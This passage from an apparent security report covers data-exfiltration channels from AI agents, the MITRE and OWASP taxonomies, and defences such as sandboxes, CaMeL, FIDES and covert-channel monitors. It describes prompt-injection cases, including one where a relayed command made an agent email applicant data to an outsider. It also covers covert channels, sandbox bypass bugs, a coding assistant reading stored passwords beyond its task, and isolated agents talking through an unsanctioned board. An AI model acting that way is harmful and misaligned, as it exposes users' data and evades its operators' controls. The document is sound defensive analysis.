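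Similar leaks come from the files that connect agents to their tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for MCP servers. It also found more than 180 in public workspaces of the agent OpenClaw, soon after the project became popular in January 2026. One of these gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation.

Udinmwen (2026) describes a different kind of accident in *'I leaked secrets'*. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the settings stored on the computer, including working passwords. In Huang and colleagues' terms, this is only internal exposure unless an outsider, such as the company that hosts the model, can see the passwords. The story covers a single case, and TechRadar tagged it with a product from NordLayer, which sells network security.

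We know much less about accidental leaks through email, search queries or private shared folders, because nobody outside the companies concerned can search them. We therefore cannot conclude from the numbers for code that code is the main way information leaves.

### Whether criminals use prompt injection

Criminals have tried to attack agents, but there is little public evidence of successful thefts through prompt injection. In April 2026 Google published a study that searched the public web for injected instructions, using Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Software first looked for phrases common in injections, and the Gemini model then classified the purpose of each suspicious passage. People reviewed the results because most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection.

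Many of the real injections were pranks, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away from a site. Google found only a few that aimed to steal data, and these were unsophisticated. One was evidently a website owner's experiment. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced attacks that researchers published in 2025.

The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The percentage alone doesn't show how many there were, since it could be a rise from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more useful targets.

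The search probably missed many injections. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and the most effective attacks now use instructions that look like normal business requests, which a search for familiar phrases can't find. The search also could not cover email, calendar invitations or support tickets, which carried the injections in many of the disclosed cases. Google sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, which could bias it either way.

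Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers a second report from the same week, by Forcepoint, which sells data protection software. Forcepoint found injected instructions on live websites, but it too searched for well-known phrases. Both reports are evidence of attempts, but these searches can't show whether an agent read the instructions and obeyed them.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into agents. If so, Google's findings from February may understate the danger. The clearest case of real theft is still the malicious mail connector postmark-mcp, which did not involve prompt injection.

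### A path between isolated agents

Some unlisted paths connect agents to one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated in July 2026 through an unsanctioned message board. An inventory based on the system's intended design would have listed no path between them, so an inventory should state how each path it describes as closed was tested.

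### How MITRE and OWASP classify leaks

*ATLAS* (2020) is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, updates it regularly and groups the techniques by the attacker's aim, such as exfiltration (stealing data). The entry most relevant to outbound channels is AML.T0086, "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation". It describes an attacker using an agent's tools to put sensitive information into an inbox, document or server that the attacker controls. Its examples are emails, documents, customer records and generated images or videos.

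Several other entries cover related techniques:

- AML.T0077 covers answers that leak data when the user's software displays them, for example by loading an image.
- AML.T0110 covers tools that someone has tampered with, including tools that change a message's recipients, as postmark-mcp did.
- AML.T0096 and AML.T0108 cover attackers who control a system through an AI service or an agent.
- AML.T0025 covers conventional data theft. As PromptRiskDB's *Exfiltration via Cyber Means* shows, it simply refers readers to ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

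OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, released its own list in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduce it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and explain that the ten entries were designed in response to real incidents. The entries, coded ASI01 to ASI10, mostly describe what goes wrong, such as an attacker changing an agent's goal (ASI01) or an agent misusing a legitimate tool (ASI02). Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* lists data theft as a possible result of both.

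The table compares the channel families with these ATLAS entries and OWASP's ten categories. "General" means an entry covers the path without naming it.

| Family | Path | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed messages | Email | Named in AML.T0086 | General (ASI01, ASI02) |
| Addressed messages | Calendar invitations | General (AML.T0086) | Named in ASI01, but as a way in |
| Shared objects | Documents | Named in AML.T0086 | General (ASI01, ASI02) |
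| Shared objects | Code commits and comments | General (AML.T0086) | General; the GitHub connector case is an example for ASI04, on supply chains |
| Requests | Images | Named in AML.T0077 | General; EchoLeak is an example for ASI01 |
| Requests | Page fetches and search queries | Unclear, because AML.T0086 concerns tools that write | General (ASI02) |
| Requests | Name lookups | Left to ATT&CK through AML.T0025 | Named in an example for ASI02 |
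| Metadata | Timing, size and order of traffic | Omitted from these entries | No category of its own |

The details about calendar invitations and name lookups come from a summary by Giskard (2025), a company that sells security tests for AI. Each OWASP entry includes examples and attack scenarios, so a path without its own category may still appear in one of them.

ATLAS is the better starting point for an inventory because several of its entries name the object that carries the data. However, its entry AML.T0086 covers tools "capable of performing write operations", and opening a web page normally counts as reading, even though it can also leak data. A developer who checked an agent's tools against this definition might examine the mail tool and skip the browser.

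OWASP's categories are more useful for choosing a remedy. The Copilot Studio and postmark-mcp leaks both used email but need different fixes. OWASP would put the first under ASI01, because a stranger's message redirected the agent, and the second under ASI04, because the tool itself was malicious. However, one channel can be spread across several entries, so a reader can go through all ten without getting a list of outbound channels.

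Companies' summaries of the OWASP list also differ on whether a leak needs an attacker. In Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, ASI02 includes tool misuse caused by ambiguous instructions, so an honest mistake could count. Palo Alto Networks mentions only manipulated prompts and control over privileges. A company that used Palo Alto Networks' summary as its checklist could easily leave out accidental leaks.

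Neither catalogue is an official standard. OWASP's list is not NIST guidance, although Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, was one of OWASP's expert reviewers. The OECD's database is closer to an official record, although the OECD says that its entries do not represent its official views. The database records incidents, so it can't serve as a checklist of channels.

### Why the catalogues lag behind

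Neither catalogue is presented as complete. OWASP's is a top ten, so it is a selection. ATLAS labels each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, where "realized" means that attackers have used it in practice. AML.T0086 is labelled realized, while AML.T0077, which covers displayed images, is only labelled demonstrated. These labels help a company decide what to deal with first, but they can only be given to known techniques.

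The dates in ATLAS give some idea of how long a technique is known before MITRE catalogues it. Rehberger reported image leaks in ChatGPT and Bing Chat in 2023, and MITRE created the entry for them in April 2025. MITRE created AML.T0086 in September 2025, seven months after Zenity told Microsoft about the email leak in Copilot Studio. In November 2025, Microsoft described malicious software that received its commands through an OpenAI service, and MITRE had an entry for the technique about seven weeks later. These are only three cases, and older entries may have covered some of the same ground in general terms.

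Advice on defences can take even longer to appear. MITRE's companion catalogue, D3FEND, links attacks to the files, messages and network traffic that defenders can monitor or protect. Its page for *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* gives the definition of AML.T0086 but has no such links yet and includes a request for contributions.

Accidental leaks are harder to add to ATLAS because its entries describe what an adversary does, and nobody attacked the developers who published their Claude Code settings. ATLAS does cover attacks that might follow such a leak. AML.T0083 describes attackers taking credentials from an agent's configuration, and another entry describes them searching public code for leaked keys. A company that read those entries could check its own repositories for exposed credentials. An agent that emails a salary letter to the wrong colleague also leaks information,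 but there is no such follow-up attack that would lead a company to look for the leak.

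## Tests of defences that do not need a complete list

A company that blocks only known channels will miss any that nobody has listed yet. It can instead block everything by default and allow only what the agent needs. Developers have applied this approach to network connections, product features, individual pieces of data and the amount of hidden information a message can carry. Each version still leaves some path for leaks, and each prevents or delays some tasks, although only some of the developers have measured how much.

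### Network sandboxes

Claude Code has an optional sandbox for the shell commands that the agent runs on a user's computer. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command has no direct route to the network. The operating system lets it connect only to a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each requested domain against an allowlist that starts empty. When a command needs a new domain, Claude Code normally asks the user for permission, but an administrator can have the proxy refuse instead.

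The operating system enforces these limits on the running program, so they hold no matter what the model is tricked into attempting. They should also stop sandboxed commands from leaking data through name lookups, which once happened in Claude Code, because the proxy looks up a name only after finding it on the list. An allowlist also stopped every leak in the *Silent Egress* experiments, but those leaks were all aimed at a server that was clearly not on the list.

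Anthropic built the sandbox partly because of approval fatigue, in which people who constantly click "approve" pay less attention to what they are approving (InfoQ, 2025).

Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks fail because of the sandbox, but its documentation lists programs that don't work inside it, including most database drivers and Docker, a common tool for running software in containers. Users can exempt such a program, which then runs with their full access. The sandbox is off by default. If it is turned on but can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless someone has changed the setting that allows this.

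Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* claims that sandboxing ensures "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated", but the documentation describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary". It warns that data can leave through a broad domain such as GitHub's, where strangers also have accounts. By default, the sandbox's proxy relies on the site name a program gives and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to reach a site other than the one it names. A company can replace the proxy with one that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

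Sandboxed commands can also read most of the computer by default, including files that hold credentials. Users can block those files or, with an experimental setting, give the command a placeholder so that it never has the real credential to leak. The proxy inserts the real value only in requests to approved sites.

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes a stricter initial rule for its coding agent, Codex. Each agent ran in its own cloud container with no internet access. Network access is still off by default when Codex runs on a user's computer, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. PromptArmor found that the cloud container can use the internet while it installs software, but not once the agent is running, unless the user changes the setting.

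Users who turn on internet access can choose a ready-made allowlist of sites that supply software packages. PromptArmor warns that this list includes sites that researchers have used to demonstrate leaks. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a further option that permits only requests meant for reading. This prevents ordinary uploads, but an agent can still leak data in the web addresses it requests.

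### Removing a capability

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" applies default denial to the design of the whole agent. Meta lists three properties:

- The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these three things in a session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. The list is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, but "change state" also covers harm without a leak, such as deleting files. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example by asking a person to approve its actions.

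Under this rule, an office assistant that reads strangers' emails and its user's private files could write a summary for the user but could not send the summary to anyone on its own. That would stop many leaks, but it would also prevent the assistant from doing much of what people want it for. Evoke Security (2025) quotes Meta's own warning that the rule is not "a finish line for mitigating risk".

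Like the trifecta, the rule does not cover accidental leaks, which need no untrusted content. Because the rule applies only within one session, an agent with memory could save private data in one session and send it in the next, much as Lampson's service could keep a customer's data until the service's owner called it. A developer also still has to know which tools communicate externally, and a mistake about this led to the leak from Atlassian's Rovo.

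OpenAI's Lockdown Mode removes features from an existing product, ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and personal accounts began to get it in June. The mode turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files or showing images in ordinary answers. ChatGPT can still browse, but only through stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. This goes further than OpenAI's check for public addresses, because a site's owner can't see which stored page the agent chose.

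OpenAI has not published how much usefulness the mode sacrifices, but the list of missing features gives a fair idea. Search results may also be out of date or unavailable. Users can switch the mode off for a single chat, which makes it more convenient but also easier to defeat.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* says the setting does not guarantee that data can't leak. Data could still leak through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques. In company workspaces, administrators choose which apps stay on. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything unless they are confident that only trusted people can see the effect. This is sensible advice, but administrators need to know each app's sharing rules to follow it.

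Zhao and colleagues would apply the same idea inside the operating system. An agent would have to declare the sites, files and tools it needs before starting, and its environment would contain nothing else. An agent that had not declared network access would have no function for looking up a domain name or opening a connection. It therefore could not leak information through a forgotten tool, but nobody has built this design.

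### CaMeL: a plan made before reading the data

Removing the email tool prevents an assistant from emailing anyone. Information-flow control can be more selective, letting data go to some people and not others. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does this with two language models and an interpreter, the program that carries out their plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these parts.

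Suppose Ann asks her assistant to summarise a salary file and email the summary to Ben. Only Ann and Ben may read the file.

1. A "privileged" model reads Ann's request and writes a short program: open the file, summarise it, email the result to Ben. It has not seen the file.
2. The interpreter opens the file and stores the text in a variable. It attaches a record of where the text came from and who may read it, in this case Ann and Ben.
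3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, writes the summary. The interpreter attaches the same restriction to it.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies a policy that every recipient must be a permitted reader. Ben is one, so the email goes out.

If Ann had asked the assistant to send the summary to her outside accountant, the interpreter would have blocked the email at the fourth step, however the quarantined model had worded the summary. A scanner's decision could depend on the wording. If the file contained a stranger's instruction to email someone else, it might affect the quarantined model's output, but that model has no email tool and the plan has no step for a second email.

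The restriction depends on where the summary came from, so the interpreter would also block a harmless sentence such as "the file is three pages long". If Ann wants her accountant to have it, someone authorised must make an exception.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, while completing about as many tasks as before. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found a larger drop in task completion in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which gave 112 professional tasks to teams of agents built on five different models. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the privileged model must write a program to handle a tool's results before seeing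 them, so the researchers had to add a description of the results' format to every tool.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One fetched information about job applicants from a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated the other two. The coordinator put a summary of the database's contents, including an injected command, into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything in those instructions as coming from its user, so it emailed the applicants' information to an outsider.

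Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that any such hierarchy of agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, separates instructions from data when one agent calls another, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

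They tested both versions with 949 attacks on each model, using a multi-agent form of AgentDojo:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL clearly helped the older models, which were easier to trick, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, so this benchmark can't show whether CaMeL makes GPT-5.5 safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in other tests. They also ran CaMeL without policies on where data may go, so the check in Ann's fourth step was off and their results measure only the benefit of fixing the plan in advance.

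Even a fixed plan can contain choices. If Ann's plan has one step for urgent emails and another for the rest, a stranger can influence which step runs by writing an urgent-looking email. The stranger can't add a step, but can pick the more harmful of the two.

Nikolaou and colleagues reduce this risk by checking the plan before any tool runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a diagram of every order in which its steps could happen. A model checker then searches the whole diagram for a path that breaks a rule, such as one that sends a message to an untrusted recipient. If it finds one, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and can rewrite the plan. To keep the diagram finite, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop might repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

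### FIDES: labels on everything the agent reads

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also labels data, but its main model can change its plan as it goes. Each piece of data has one label for who may read it and another for whether it is trusted. When the agent combines two documents, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is trusted only if both documents are. If Ann, Ben and the accountant may read one document but only Ann and Ben may read the other, the accountant may not read a summary of the two.

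FIDES can enforce two policies. The first lets an agent take a consequential action, such as paying a bill, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. The second lets it send information only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

The first policy would severely limit an ordinary agent, because once its model has read a stranger's email, everything the model does afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore puts untrusted text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. A quarantined model can work on the text, as in CaMeL. FIDES can also restrict that model to a yes-or-no answer, for example on whether an email asks for a meeting. One bit is too little to carry a new instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. But one bit can be enough to leak a private fact in full, as Schroeder de Witt shows in the strategic confinement argument.

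Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Excluding cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES without its policies, and none against FIDES with them. The 21 succeeded because the main model sometimes opened a variable and read the untrusted text.

The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

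| Tasks | Unprotected agent | Ordinary agent with the policies | FIDES with the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four groups, FIDES reduced the completion rate from 84% with no protection to 50%, a loss of about 34 points. The paper's summary reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that basic agent was under the same policies as FIDES.

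FIDES can complete some of these tasks with a better model. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, it completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, so a current one would probably do better. But some tasks fail because the policies forbid them. For example, several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the first policy should prevent if the file is untrusted.

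The labels in this test were also unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company labelling its own data cannot know which types of data future attacks will use. If it labelled a malicious email as trusted, FIDES would not treat that email as dangerous.

FIDES deliberately aims for less than noninterference. It controls where data goes, but not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent uses, or in what order. Suppose Ann asks the assistant to invite her accountant to a meeting if the salary file mentions a bonus. Even if the invitation contains nothing from the file, an accountant who knows about the request can infer from receiving it that the file mentions a bonus. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such leaks would essentially mean banning any publicly visible action after the agent has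 read something private. Their model also excludes the timing and size of network traffic.

### Limiting how much can leak

A capacity limit can reduce some leaks that labels don't prevent, such as information hidden in the way a permitted message is written. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, published in May 2026, describes a single software checkpoint for an agent's outgoing text. The checkpoint first normalises each message, for instance by removing invisible characters and putting data fields in a standard order. It then looks for credentials, estimates how much hidden information the message could still carry, and may rewrite, delay or cancel it. If one of the enforcing steps crashes, the checkpoint cancels the message.

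Each destination has a budget of hidden bits that refills at a fixed rate. A suspicious message uses some of the budget, and when none is left, further suspicious messages have to wait or are lost. Estimates of how many bits a message could hide are deliberately high, so harmless attachments can exhaust a budget too. A receiver who can observe ten destinations could collect ten times the limit, so a company would also need a limit on the total.

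The monitor's developer, Alfredo Metere, tested it with 15 programs that hide data in text, timing, images or sound. To measure what got through, he compared each hidden bit *X* with the bit *Y* that the receiver recovered, using their mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))].

With random bits, the score is 1 if the receiver always recovers the right bit and 0 if the output reveals nothing about it. Under full enforcement, 14 of the 15 programs scored 0. The exception hid data in the average brightness of images. Removing that channel would require making every image equally bright, so the monitor instead rounds brightness to one of eight levels, which leaves up to three bits per image. A 256-bit key could then fit in 86 images, unless the budget ran out first.

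The default settings are weaker because they avoid changing ordinary messages. They reduced the capacity of the text channels by 60.2% on average, but readers can't check this figure because it covers 11 channels and the printed table lists only ten. Data hidden in spacing, punctuation, word choice or encoded text still got through in full, although the monitor flagged every case.

Rounding message send times left about a fifth of the timing channel open, so the strictest setting releases messages at a fixed pace, which delays them. Metere acknowledges that users would notice the delay but gives no figures for it or for how often the monitor would damage legitimate messages.

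A score of 0 shows only that one hiding method and its matching receiver failed. A channel's capacity depends on the best possible method, so these measurements can prove that a channel is open but not that it is closed. Metere chose the 15 programs himself, and his company, Enclawed, builds the product he was testing. He invites others to add their own programs, which would make the test more convincing.

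Capacity limits work best when the secret is very large. In May 2025 Anthropic announced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Copying a hypothetical one-terabyte set of weights at 100 kilobytes per second would take almost four months, which would give the security team time to notice. At the same speed, a 32-byte key would leak in less than a millisecond.

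### Paths around the checkpoint

Default denial removes the need to list every hostile destination. It also makes mistakes easier to notice, because a task fails when an administrator forgets to allow a site it needs, whereas an administrator who forgets to block a hostile site may never find out.

However, a checkpoint controls only what passes through it, so somebody still has to find every path that goes around it. The developers list some of these paths themselves:

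| Checkpoint | What it does not cover |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | Claude Code's own web and file tools, local MCP servers, and scripts that Claude Code starts automatically |
| Lockdown Mode | Codex's network access, and any apps that a company's administrators leave on |
| The outbound reference monitor | Interactive parts of messages, details such as the channel they go to, and images or sound unless the company adds another checkpoint |

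Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages follows separate rules from its sandboxed commands, so someone who allows those commands to contact only three sites might reasonably but wrongly expect the limit to apply to the whole program. Anthropic suggests running the whole program in a container or virtual machine, which puts all these local tools behind one boundary. That boundary still can't control what an outside service does with a request it has accepted, as the Cowork and ReLeak cases showed.

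Other bypasses come from errors, so no documentation would list them. In 2025, a bug in Claude Code's sandbox (CVE-2025-66479) caused an empty list of allowed domains to allow every site instead of blocking them all. Before version 2.1.285, a downloaded project's settings file could also override a user's decision never to let commands run outside the sandbox. One of the ReLeak attacks got data out of a sandbox that was meant to be cut off from the network.

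The list of bypasses is probably still much shorter than a list of every outbound channel, at least for an agent confined to one computer, where the developer controls the whole boundary.

Tests can find some of the bypasses. Anthropic suggests having Claude run a few harmless commands that should fail if the sandbox is on. It warns that commands the user types usually run outside the sandbox, so they don't test it. A company can also monitor the agent's traffic from a separate machine, which will record an unexpected connection whichever tool made it. This monitoring would have exposed the empty-list bug on the first forbidden connection, but it would not expose an upload to a stranger's account on an approved service.
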